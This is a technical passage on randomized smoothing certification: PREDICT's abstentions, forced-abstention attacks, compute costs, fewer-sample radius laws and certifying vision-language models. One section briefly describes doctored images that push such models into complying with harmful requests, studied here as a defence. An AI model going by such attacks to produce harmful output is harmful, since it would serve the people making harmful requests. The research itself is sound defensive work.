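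Testing only the top two classes works because PREDICT compares vote counts. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) covers independent Gaussian measurements with different variances, where a class ranked below the runner-up can have a larger variance and so a better chance than the runner-up of being the true best. Average softmax scores also differ in variance from class to class, so a version of PREDICT that uses them can't rely on testing only the top two.

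### "Exactly α" should read "at most α"

In their proof, Cohen and colleagues state that if a wrong class wins the vote, PREDICT returns it with probability exactly α, citing Hung and Fithian. The level in the original theorem is exact only in the worst case over all possible class probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the test chooses randomly at the borderline count, which PREDICT does not do.

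The real probability of a wrong label is lower. With 100 votes and two classes almost exactly tied, a wrong winner passes the test with probability 0.00087. Since the wrong class wins only about half the time, the chance of a wrong label is about 0.00044. With true probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it is roughly one in 100,000. This doesn't affect PREDICT's guarantee in Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues, which states only that the probability is "at most α".

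Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, found two mistakes in Hung and Fithian's paper. The first is a claim that α can be raised by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K classes. Sood shows that this is false for proving that the winner is strictly the most likely class, because the error is already exactly α when two classes tie and the others are negligible. The claim does hold for the weaker statement that the winner is at least as likely as its rival. PREDICT needs only this weaker statement, because g is undefined when two classes tie. A one-sided test is therefore enough for a classifier with two classes, and PREDICT could safely return a label on a split of 66 to 34.

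The second mistake concerns ties for first place, where Sood shows that the test can exceed its stated level when it compares the winner with one particular class. This hardly matters for PREDICT. A three-way tie of this kind requires a third class with as many votes as the average of the two being compared. PREDICT then demands a lead of about twice as many standard deviations as the two classes alone would require, so it returns false labels at a rate far below α.

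### Two different reasons to abstain

PREDICT tests whether one class is ahead of the others, while CERTIFY tests whether one class has more than half of the probability. In the earlier example where f returns "cat" with probability 0.45 and "fox" with probability 0.10, CERTIFY abstains however many votes it draws, but 100 votes can be enough for PREDICT. If they split into 45 for "cat", 10 for "fox" and 45 scattered over other classes, the p-value for 45 against 10 is about two in a million, and PREDICT returns "cat".

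CERTIFY can also return a label when PREDICT abstains. If 100 estimation votes split 66 to 34, CERTIFY returns a label with a radius of about 0.002 at σ = 0.5, while PREDICT abstains on the same counts. This happens because CERTIFY chooses its candidate class beforehand and uses a one-sided bound. In practice the difference is tiny, and the usual sample sizes matter far more.

PREDICT abstains only when it has too few votes to separate the top two classes. The next table gives the approximate number of votes required at α = 0.001. The last row assumes that the remaining 45% of the probability is spread thinly over many classes.

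| Probabilities of the top two classes | Votes for an even chance of a label | Votes for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 27,000 | 79,000 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1,100 | 3,200 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 280 | 790 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 70 | 190 |
| 0.45 and 0.10 | 50 | 130 |

Abstention can largely determine a certification result. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* compares ordinary Gaussian noise, equally strong in every direction, with noise adapted to the traffic data. For one language model and data set at σ = 0.25, certification abstained on 68% of the samples with ordinary noise and 8% with adapted noise. The paper attributes most of the 72-point difference in certified accuracy to this 60-point difference in abstention. Part of the 68% may be due to the small number of estimation votes. To avoid abstention, a class needs 123 of 200 votes,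 or 61.5%, but only 50.5% of 100,000 votes. On another data set, the smoothed classifier labelled only 30–42% of the samples correctly, so fewer abstentions would help little.

### How often PREDICT abstains on real images

Cohen and colleagues measured PREDICT on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. Because g(x) can't be computed exactly, they used the class with the most votes out of 100,000 as the reference.

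| Votes n | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained | Accuracy among answered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 70% |

The last column is computed from the others. The share of answers that disagreed with the reference rounds to zero at every n, so nearly all the wrong labels were for images that g itself misclassifies.

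PREDICT abstained on 1% of images with 10,000 votes, according to both the main text and a table in the appendix. A sentence beside that table gives 4%, but that is the value for 1,000 votes. The 1% figure is right because the table row then adds up to 100%.

Increasing the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 reduced the abstention rate by 11 percentage points. Four of those points became correct labels and seven became wrong ones, so most of the abstentions at n = 100 were on images that g misclassifies. Cohen and colleagues conclude that using only 100 votes loses little accuracy. The abstentions are useful to someone who can handle them separately, because they raise the accuracy of the remaining answers from 70% to 74%. However, these figures are averages over ordinary images, and an attacker can choose images for which the vote is close.

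### The classifier that actually runs

The theorem guarantees the robustness of g, a deterministic function. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) points out that the certified radius assumes that a "genie" reveals the class probabilities, whereas a defender runs a different classifier, built from n random votes. Two runs of this classifier on the same image can give different results.

The difference matters most if the system returns the majority class without a test. When the true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, a plain majority of 100 votes returns the wrong label in about 16% of runs. PREDICT abstains in about 99% of runs, and nearly all the labels it returns are right.

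For the same reason, a wrong majority vote near a certified input doesn't prove that the certificate is false. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) raises this objection to a reported attack on smoothing certificates, which it could not reproduce and which appeared to rely on the majority vote alone. Refuting a certificate requires showing that g itself changes its label, which takes a statistically significant gap in votes between the wrong class and the certified one. PREDICT tests for such a gap.

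Very few votes are enough when the measure is ordinary accuracy. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compared smoothing that draws fresh noise for every prediction with smoothing that reuses one fixed set of noise vectors. Under attack, the accuracies of the two versions converged at about five noisy copies. The paper concludes that the measured robustness comes from combining several predictions around the input and doesn't depend on the noise being unpredictable. However, PREDICT's guarantee needs at least eleven votes.

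### Forced abstention

Inside the certified radius, g keeps its label, so PREDICT returns a different label with probability at most α, though it may abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can look for a perturbation that leaves the top class with just over half the probability and a rival with just under half. The certificate still holds, but PREDICT abstains almost every time.

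In the worst case the theorem allows, an input with p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.5 has a certified radius of 1.16. The next table shows how PREDICT behaves with 100 votes as the attacker's perturbation approaches that radius.

| Size of the perturbation | Lowest possible share of the top class | PREDICT abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | almost never |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 22% |
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 78% |
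| 1.1 | 0.55 | 99% |

Returning the majority class instead of abstaining would be worse. At a distance of 1.1, the attacker would get a wrong label in about 16% of runs, even though g is provably correct there.

The figures describe the least favourable base classifier, and a real network's top class may lose its share more slowly. Abstention under attack also occurs in experiments. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) attacked smoothed networks and varied the number of votes, n, that PREDICT used. Accuracy under attack rose with n, which the paper attributes to fewer abstentions.

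### The radius within which an answer is reliable

Cohen and colleagues suggest proving a version of their theorem that keeps the top class ahead by a margin, but they don't derive it. The derivation is short for the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With n = 100 and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns the top class at least 99% of the time if that class has a probability of at least about 0.767. This covers the worst case, in which a single rival gets all the other votes. The top class then needs 67 votes, and a class with a probability of about 0.767 gets at least that many in 99% of runs.

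Next, use the lower limit on the top class's probability after a perturbation δ, which is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). It stays at or above q as long as ‖δ‖ is at most

R_n = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

This is the certified radius minus σΦ⁻¹(q). The deduction depends on n, α, σ and the desired chance of an answer, but not on the input, so a developer needs to compute it only once. For large n, it is about 7σ/√n at these settings.

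| Votes n | Share of votes needed | q | Deduction | Reliable radius for p_A = 0.99, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 0.767 | 0.73σ | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 55.3% | 0.589 | 0.22σ | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 0.528 | 0.07σ | 1.13 |
| 100,000 | 50.5% | 0.509 | 0.02σ | 1.15 |

With 100 votes, the radius falls from 1.16 to about 0.80. Inputs with a certified radius below 0.36 have no reliable radius at this setting. In practice p_A is unknown, so we use the lower confidence bound from CERTIFY instead. In the earlier example, where "cat" received 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the certified radius is 1.145 and the reliable radius for predictions with 100 votes is 0.78.

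A certified-accuracy curve computed with 100,000 votes overstates how often a service that predicts with 100 votes will answer correctly under attack. Shifting the curve left by 0.73σ corrects for this. With 10,000 votes per prediction, the shift is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

Fischer and colleagues define their smoothed model to return a class only if its probability exceeds a threshold τ of at least one half, and to abstain otherwise. They give every returned class the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). Their theorem is that the model's output stays the same within this radius, which is too strong because the model can abstain there. If the probability of "cat" is just above τ = 0.75 at x, it can fall almost to one half at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(0.75), and the model would abstain long before that point. The same calculation proves that "cat" remains the most likely class throughout the radius,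 so the model never switches to another class. Guaranteeing an answer at every point within a distance r requires a class probability at x of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + r/σ).

### What a system should do when PREDICT abstains

The simplest response to an abstention is to draw more votes, but rerunning PREDICT with the same α until it returns a label is not safe. If the two leading classes are almost tied, each run with 100 votes returns a label with probability 0.00087, and someone who repeats the run until a label appears will get the wrong one almost half the time.

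Splitting α between a fixed number of attempts avoids the problem. If a first run of 100 votes and a second run of 1,000 fresh votes each use α/2, the chance of a wrong label from either run is still at most α. The winner of two classes then needs only slightly more votes, 68 instead of 67 in the first run and 556 instead of 553 in the second. On the ImageNet classifier above, about 12% of images would go to the second run, for an average of around 220 votes per image. The abstention rate would be close to the 4% achieved with 1,000 votes.

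Some inputs will remain undecided, either because they naturally lie near a decision boundary of g or because someone has deliberately moved them there. The right default depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A photo-sorting tool can return the majority class and mark it as unverified. If a network intrusion detector lets traffic through when it abstains, attackers only need to force an abstention to get in. If it blocks the traffic instead, attackers who can slightly alter legitimate connections can disrupt them. Passing undecided cases to a person works for the 12% or 4% of ordinary images, but an attacker who can easily produce abstentions can overwhelm the reviewers.

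A model with many outputs can abstain on some and answer the rest. Fischer and colleagues do this for image segmentation, where the model labels every pixel. Labels are naturally uncertain where two objects meet. Their procedure abstains only on the unstable pixels, whereas one that required a certificate for every pixel would abstain on the whole image because of a single unstable pixel.

### Scoring abstentions

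Abstentions count as failures in certified accuracy and in the 65% accuracy that Cohen and colleagues report for PREDICT with 100 votes, so a classifier cannot improve its score by refusing hard inputs. Accuracy among answered images, 74% in the same experiment, better describes what a user sees when the classifier returns a label, but a classifier that answers only the easiest 1% of inputs could score close to 100%.

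Under attack, whether to abstain or return a label depends on what the attacker wants. If the system abstains, an attacker who needs a specific wrong label fails, but one who wants to disrupt the service succeeds. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses certified robustness to limit what a model's answers reveal about its inputs. It reports abstentions wherever it measures certified radii, because an abstained input has no valid radius and leaving it out would overstate the guarantee. In its experiments with attackers who try to reconstruct private information or copy the model, the model always returns a label. Otherwise, attacks might fail only because the model abstained, which would make the defence look more effective than it is.

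*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* also reports the smoothed classifier's accuracy over all samples, including those where certification abstained. This separates inputs that the classifier gets wrong from those it gets right but that cannot be certified from the votes. Results for PREDICT are clearest when they list the shares of correct, wrong and abstained inputs separately, along with n and α. Readers can then calculate accuracy both with abstentions counted as failures and among answered inputs only.

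## What certification and prediction cost in compute

Nearly all the cost of smoothing comes from running the base classifier. One certificate takes n₀ + n forward passes, followed by a single Beta quantile calculation. Certifying m inputs therefore takes

computing time = m × (n₀ + n) × t,

where t is the time per noisy copy. Graphics processors (GPUs) run many copies at once in a batch, so t is the time for one batch divided by the number of copies in it.

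Sampling takes most of the time even when the calculation after it is more complex. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies models that predict numbers instead of classes by solving an optimisation problem for each certificate. With 10,000 samples, a certificate takes 5 to 10 seconds on an A100 GPU, and the optimisation typically accounts for less than one second of that.

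The passes are independent, so any number of GPUs can share them. With batches of 1,000, 101 GPUs could finish a standard certificate of 100,100 passes in the time of one batch, though the total computing time would stay the same. The procedure can also run the 100 selection samples alongside the others, then pick the class from them and compute the bound from the remaining 100,000.

### Running times from 2019 to 2026

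In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, using an RTX 2080 Ti GPU and 100,000 estimation samples. Predicting the label of an ImageNet image with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds, about 1/700 of the time needed to certify it. Prediction took 1.5 milliseconds per sample, compared with 1.1 milliseconds for certification, perhaps because a small batch uses the GPU less efficiently.

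More recent papers report similar times for ordinary networks. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) timed many smoothing methods on one A800 GPU. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives a time for standard smoothing on four older V100 GPUs. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026) used an RTX 4090 and put a denoiser in front of the classifier. The last column of the table is the time multiplied by the number of GPUs and divided by the number of votes.

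| Source | Task | GPUs | Votes | Time per input | GPU time per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100,000 | 15 s | 0.15 ms |
| Lei and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100,000 | 4 s | 0.04 ms |
| Sun, Mao and Vechev | CIFAR-10, with denoiser | 1 | 10,000 | 14 s | 1.4 ms |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 100,000 | 110 s | 1.1 ms |
| *Universal Asymmetric Randomization* | ImageNet | 4 | 100,000 | 27 s | 1.1 ms |
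| Lei and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 100,000 | 80 s | 0.8 ms |
| Lei and colleagues | ImageNet, with denoiser | 1 | 10,000 | 232 s | 23 ms |
| Seferis and colleagues | Vision-language model | 4 | 1,000 | 38 s | 150 ms |

An ordinary ImageNet network takes about a millisecond per vote in all three measurements. The comparison is rough because the hardware and software both differ. Lei and colleagues certified an image with their own network in 53 seconds, compared with 80 seconds for the classical methods, and they attribute the difference to newer software toolkits.

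### When each vote needs a larger model

A denoiser lets a developer smooth an existing classifier without training it on noisy images. The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Every noisy copy must then pass through both the denoiser and the classifier.

With a denoiser, the time per vote on ImageNet rose from 0.8 to 23 milliseconds in the timings of Lei and colleagues. Almost all of the increase came from the denoiser, even though it removed all the noise in a single step. They also timed DiffSmooth, which denoises each copy once and then classifies several slightly altered versions of the result. Going from 5 to 15 classifications per copy added 54 seconds for 10,000 copies, or about half a millisecond per classification.

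*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that when noise is removed in several steps, the time grows in proportion to the number of steps and errors accumulate from step to step. DensePure, which uses several steps, took 17 minutes per image with 10,000 votes. Denoising each copy five times and taking a majority vote raised this to 52 minutes.

The extra computation improves certified accuracy mainly at small radii. At radius 0.5, one-step denoising had a certified accuracy of 61.0%, compared with 57% for the best networks trained directly on noisy images. The slowest version of DensePure reached 64.6% but took 13.5 times the computing time of one-step denoising. At radius 2.0, one-step denoising reached 21.2% and the slowest DensePure 18.4%, while a network trained on attacked noisy images reached 27% with much less computation.

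Sun, Mao and Vechev add a second smoothed classifier, which chooses the noise level for each input. Its choice must also stay the same throughout the certified radius, so they certify both classifiers, each with half of α. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 22.6 seconds with this method and 14.1 with a fixed noise level. The extra 8.5 seconds go to 10,000 more denoising passes and 10,000 passes through a small network. The two stages must run one after the other, because the first sets the noise level for the second's samples.

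By comparison, Multiscale, an earlier method that tries one noise level after another, takes 20.2 seconds on average but 42.2 seconds for inputs that need all three levels. An attacker could exploit this in a live service by sending only inputs that need all three.

Each vote takes even more compute with the vision-language model that Seferis and colleagues smoothed, because the model generates its answer one token at a time and a second model then classifies the answer. At the speed they measured for 1,000 votes, 100,000 votes would take more than an hour on four A100 GPUs, so they look for ways to use far fewer.

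### A worked estimate

Sun, Mao and Vechev do not give a certification time for ImageNet, but one can estimate it from the compute they used for training. To train the model that chooses the noise level, they certified every training image at each candidate noise level with 100 votes.

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, 100 votes per image at each of 3 noise levels comes to 15 million votes. These took 6 hours on one GPU, or 1.44 milliseconds per vote, which is close to the 1.41 milliseconds calculated from the measured certification time.

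For ImageNet, 1.28 million images × 2 noise levels × 100 votes is 256 million votes. These took 42.2 hours on 128 GPUs, or about 76 milliseconds per vote if every GPU was busy throughout. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million. At this cost per vote, the formula gives:

| Task on ImageNet | 10,000 votes per image | 100,000 votes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Certify one image | 13 minutes | 2.1 hours |
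| Certify 500 images at one noise level | 4.4 days | 44 days |
| Certify 500 images at three noise levels | 13 days | 132 days |

These are times for a single GPU. With 128 GPUs, the largest task would take about a day but use the same total GPU time. One prediction with 100 votes would take 7.6 seconds.

### Certifying before release and certifying every query

A developer who certifies a test set before release runs the certification once for each version of the model. At 80 seconds per image, 500 ImageNet images take 11 hours of GPU time per noise level, which is small compared with the compute needed to train many networks. The result is an average over the test set and doesn't include a radius for images that users send later.

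The next table shows how many GPUs a service would need to run day and night if it certified every query and received a million ImageNet-sized images a day. The estimates use the compute per vote that Lei and colleagues measured.

| Work per query | Ordinary network (0.8 ms per vote) | With one-step denoiser (23 ms per vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict with 100 votes | 1 | 27 |
| Certify with 10,000 votes | 94 | 2,700 |
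| Certify with 100,000 votes | 930 | 27,000 |

Without smoothing, the network would use about 1% of one GPU. Smoothed prediction is therefore practical for many services, but certifying every query with the standard settings is practical only where queries are few and each decision matters a great deal.

Certifying images as they arrive gives information that testing before release cannot. If an attacker has changed an image by less than the radius certified for the version received, the smoothed classifier would have given the original image the same label. A service could therefore predict every label with 100 votes and certify only the decisions where an attack would do serious harm.

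*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* notes that robots and vehicles may need to certify decisions on the spot, but their processors have too little memory and computing power to run large batches. If such a device ran one noisy copy at a time, at 20 milliseconds each, a prediction with 100 votes would take 2 seconds and a standard certificate would take 33 minutes.

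### Why papers certify only 500 images

Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which takes about 42 hours per noise level at 15 seconds per image. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would have taken 64 days per noise level, so they certified 500 of them.

Many later papers use samples of similar size. Delattre and colleagues still certified 500 ImageNet images in 2025, although they used a tenth of the usual number of votes. Lei and colleagues used 500 images from each data set. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), another diffusion-based method, used 250 ImageNet images, each from a different class, which leaves out three quarters of the classes.

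Computing time is mostly no longer a reason to certify only a small sample of test images for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, since the whole test set takes 11 hours at 4 seconds per image. It is as strong a reason as ever for classifiers with large denoisers.

Accuracy measured on a small sample is uncertain, because another 500 images would give a different figure. For a random sample of m images with certified accuracy a, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/m), and the 95% margin of error is about twice that.

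| Images certified | Margin of error at 50% accuracy | GPU time at 110 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±6.2 points | 8 hours |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 31 hours |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 13 days |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points | 64 days |

Cohen and colleagues report 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on 500 ImageNet images, so certified accuracy on the full data set could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 53%. Their guaranteed figure of 48% allows for false certificates among the 500 images, but not for uncertainty from the choice of those images.

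Comparing two classifiers on the same 500 images is more precise, since only the images on which they differ matter, but small differences can still easily arise by chance. With 10,000 votes, Lei and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 62.6% at radius 0.5 for their own network and 61.0% for one-step denoising, a gap of eight images. Suppose exactly one classifier succeeded on 50 of the images, split 29 to 21. Two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. At radius 1.5 the gap is 29 images, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance under the same assumption.

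For small and medium radii, it is often better to certify more images with fewer votes each. The same 50 million passes can certify 500 images with 100,000 votes each or 5,000 images with 10,000 votes each, and the second choice reduces the margin of error in certified accuracy from 4.4 to 1.4 points. It also lowers certified accuracy slightly. To certify a radius of σ, an input needs a vote share of about 0.845 with 100,000 votes and 0.853 with 10,000, so only inputs between these two values lose their certificate at that radius. Near the radius cap, 100,000 votes are still necessary.

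### Batch size, numerical precision and noise

A larger batch reduces the time per vote until it fills the GPU. After that, total time grows in proportion to the number of votes. Seferis and colleagues saw this in their vision-language model, where certification took about 1.6 seconds for any number of votes up to about 50, then 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. The first 50 votes add no waiting time but still occupy the GPUs. Seferis and colleagues warn that the advantage may disappear in a commercial service, where queries from different users share a batch.

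Batch size doesn't affect the guarantee as long as the network processes each copy separately. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the base classifier's output must not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. Normalising each copy using the average of its batch also makes the votes dependent on each other, so developers must switch this off before certifying.

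Lower numerical precision can also reduce the compute needed. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory they need, which allows larger batches. Rounding inside the network does not invalidate the certificate, because the rounded network is just another base classifier. The developer must then use the same precision for certification and prediction.

Rounding when the noise is added to the image can produce false certificates. Voráček and Hein propose a procedure that prevents this and report that it takes essentially no extra time for images. They also discuss an earlier method for embedded devices that avoids floating-point errors by using only integer arithmetic, but its certificates are approximate and it does not cover some modern architectures, such as transformers.

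Generating the noise takes little time if the GPU does it. Each noisy copy of an ImageNet image needs 150,528 random numbers, while ResNet-50, the network Cohen and colleagues used for ImageNet, performs roughly four billion multiplications per copy. A standard certificate needs about 15 billion random numbers, which would take 150 seconds on a single CPU core that produces 100 million Gaussian numbers per second. That is longer than the 110 seconds Cohen and colleagues needed for the whole certificate. Reusing the same noise for many images avoids this work, but the failures on different images are then no longer independent.

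Choosing the noise distribution for each image adds little time if a network does it once per image. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, a network that sets the mean and spread of the noise for each image increased the time per certificate from 27.09 to 27.43 seconds.

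## Accepting a smaller radius for far fewer samples

The simplest way to reduce the computation needed for certification is to draw fewer estimation samples. The guarantee still holds, but the radius shrinks by an amount that depends on the input's top-class probability p_A.

### How the radius shrinks when the votes are split

The normal approximation puts a typical lower bound at p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), with z = 3.09 for α = 0.001. The typical certified radius is then

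R_n ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)).

For large n, the curve Φ⁻¹ is almost straight over such a short distance. Its slope at p_A is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the height of the bell curve, so the radius lost is about

(σz/√n) × √(p_A(1 − p_A)) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)).

Taking four times as many votes halves the loss in radius. The factor after the multiplication sign is 1.3 for p_A = 0.7, 1.7 for 0.9 and 3.7 for 0.99. Inputs with a higher p_A therefore lose more radius, but their radius is larger to begin with.

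The table gives radii in units of σ, assuming the vote share equals p_A and α = 0.001. Percentages are the loss in radius compared with unlimited samples.

| p_A | Method | 100 votes | 1,000 votes | 100,000 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Clopper–Pearson | 0.109 (−79%) | 0.395 (−25%) | 0.512 (−2%) | 0.524 |
| | Normal approximation | 0.147 | 0.399 | 0.512 | |
| 0.9 | Clopper–Pearson | 0.757 (−41%) | 1.114 (−13%) | 1.265 (−1%) | 1.282 |
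| | Normal approximation | 0.868 | 1.130 | 1.265 | |
| 0.99 | Clopper–Pearson | 1.349 (−42%) | 1.978 (−15%) | 2.290 (−2%) | 2.326 |
| | Normal approximation | 1.742 (impossible) | 2.060 | 2.291 | |

The approximation overestimates the radius throughout the 100-vote column. For p_A = 0.99 it gives a radius above 1.50σ, the largest that 100 votes can certify, because only one dissenting vote is expected, which is too few for the square-root formula.

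Reducing the number of votes from 100,000 to 1,000 shrinks the radius of these three inputs by between 12% and 23%. Reducing it further to 100 shrinks the radius by another third for the two inputs with higher p_A, and by most of what remained for the input with p_A = 0.7.

### A law for the average radius

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng turned this calculation into a rule for a whole test set in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*. Their theorem for a single input is the formula for R_n above. The theorem assumes at least 30 samples, a p_A bounded away from 0 and 1, and two error terms small enough to ignore. One of these terms is the variance of the vote share times the curvature of Φ⁻¹. With 1,000 votes, it is negligible at p_A = 0.99 (about 0.03) but not at p_A = 0.9999, where it is about 2.4 and the true radius is 3.7σ.

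They then replace Φ⁻¹(p) with an approximation that is easy to integrate, 5.063 × (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135), and average over the test set. If p_A is spread over an interval from β to 1 with β of at least 0.8, the result is

average radius with n samples ≈ (1 − 1.64z/√n) × average radius with unlimited samples.

If p_A is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the factor 1.64 becomes 2. The noise level cancels out, so the radius shrinks by the same proportion at every σ. The law predicts that 100 votes give 49% of the radius that unlimited votes would give, 1,000 votes give 84%, and 100,000 votes give 98%.

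They tested the law on the networks that Cohen and colleagues released. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5:

| Votes | Average certified radius | Share of the 10,000-vote radius | Share predicted by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.119 | 24% | below zero |
| 100 | 0.276 | 55% | 52% |
| 250 | 0.354 | 71% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.430 | 86% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 0.501 | 100% | 100% |

The fit is good from 100 votes upwards. The abstract's claim is less precise. According to it, using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by about 20%. On CIFAR-10, cutting 10,000 votes to 1,000 reduced the radius by 13–19%, depending on the noise level, but cutting them to 100 reduced it by 45–49%. The text of the 2024 paper gives about 50% for the hundredfold cut. The loss depends on the number of votes left. Under the law, the radius shrinks by 15% when 100,000 votes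 are cut to 1,000 and by 48% when 10,000 are cut to 100, although both are hundredfold cuts.

The ImageNet results fit the law less well. Between the 10,000-vote and 1,000-vote columns, the average radius falls by 30% at σ = 0.25 and by 24% at σ = 1, while the law predicts 12%. The 10,000-vote column is probably mislabelled, because its values (0.477, 0.734 and 0.875) almost exactly match the averages that Sun and colleagues report for 100,000 votes, and the accompanying text describes a cut from 100,000 votes. Even if the column does show results for 100,000 votes, the law predicts a loss of only 15%. The σ = 0.5 row isn't useful for testing the law, because its 1,000-vote entry (0.602) is 28% above its 500-vote entry, while the other two rows gain about 10% at that step.

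### Smoothing a vision-language model

In 2025, Seferis and colleagues applied the law to vision-language models, for which 100,000 votes are infeasible. They added Gaussian noise to the image and left the prompt unchanged, so the certificate covers only changes to the image.

Free text has no fixed set of classes, and two answers that mean the same thing rarely use the same words. The second model that sorts the answers, which Seferis and colleagues call the oracle, can work in three ways:

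- For content moderation, it labels each answer harmful or harmless.
- For a robot with a fixed list of commands, it maps each answer to one command and corrects typing errors.
- For open questions, it compares each new answer with the earlier ones, and either adds a vote to an answer with the same meaning or starts a new class.

The third method's guarantee is the least secure. The binomial bound requires votes to be counted for a class fixed in advance, but this method's classes depend on which answers come first. Its theorem also assumes that only two kinds of answer exist.

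The oracle makes mistakes. Suppose it gives the wrong label with probability ε, equally often in both directions. If the model's answers are truly harmless with probability p, the oracle calls them harmless with probability

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

Solving for p gives p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), so the same formula converts a lower bound on q into a lower bound on p. With a lower bound of 0.90 on q and ε = 0.05, the bound on p is 0.944. At σ = 0.5, this raises the radius from 0.641 to 0.797.

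The correction raises the bound, so overstating ε is dangerous. If the oracle in this example never errs, p may be 0.90 and the larger radius may be false. The formula therefore needs the exact error rate or a lower limit on it, and a guarantee that the rate is at most 5% is not enough. Seferis and colleagues prove that the uncorrected bound on q is safe for any unknown ε below one half, provided that bound is above one half.

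This proof depends on the errors being symmetric. It fails if the oracle never raises a false alarm but misses 5% of harmful answers, which is the kind of error a moderation system needs to avoid. If only 49% of a model's answers are harmless, such an oracle labels 51.6% of them harmless, and 100,000 votes would certify "harmless" even though most of the answers are harmful.

A weaker claim avoids the problem. If the vision-language model and the oracle are treated together as one base classifier, the ordinary certificate guarantees that the majority verdict does not change, whether or not it is right. This holds even if the model's text generation is random and the same noisy image can produce different answers, because the chance of a "harmless" verdict on each noisy image is still a number between 0 and 1, and the radius formula holds for averages of such numbers.

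The experiments use LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Gemma 2 as the oracle, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The prompts are 40 harmful requests from earlier work on attacks in which a doctored image pushes the model into complying. Seferis and colleagues drew up to 10,000 noisy images per prompt and found that:

- 100 samples gave about 60% of the average radius obtained with 1,000, and about half of that obtained with 10,000;
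- 80 to 100 samples lost around 10% of the certified accuracy obtained with 1,000, and about 15% of that obtained with 10,000;
- at least one prompt could not be certified at all, because the model complied on most noisy images, and a handful of samples was enough to predict this.

The results were similar at σ = 0.25 and σ = 1, with the Llama 3.2 vision model, and with a second set of images. Cutting the number of samples from 1,000 to 100 reduced the radius by 40% and made certification more than ten times faster.

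The radii are small in absolute terms. A unanimous vote of 100 samples at σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.75. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation of that norm changes each colour value by half a brightness level out of 255. Even 10,000 unanimous votes allow a change of only about one level. Seferis and colleagues describe their method as provably defending against current attacks on these models, but this holds only for attacks within the certified radius.

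*Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models* (2026) addresses the same attacks but provides no certificate. It adds noise to the model's internal representation of the input and measures how often attacks succeed.

### Does the law hold at large radii?

The 2025 version of the law is presented as needing weaker assumptions. It allows p_A to lie mostly above 0.7 instead of 0.8, and it no longer requires p_A to be spread evenly. Dropping the even spread adds nothing, because the 2024 proof already works for any distribution above β, according to a remark in it. The lower threshold of 0.7 doesn't follow from the formula. The proof treats a function h(p) as constant at 12.14 from β to 1, which gives the figure 1.64 (0.135 × 12.14). Evaluated directly, h is 18.7 at p = 0.7, falls to 9.6 at 0.95, then rises to 11.8 at 0.99 and 20.6 at 0.999, and grows without limit as p approaches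 1.

The table shows what share of its unlimited radius each input keeps, using the exact bound and the vote count closest to np_A.

| p_A | Unlimited radius | 100 votes | 1,000 votes | 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.52σ | 21% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 59% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 58% | 85% | 98% |
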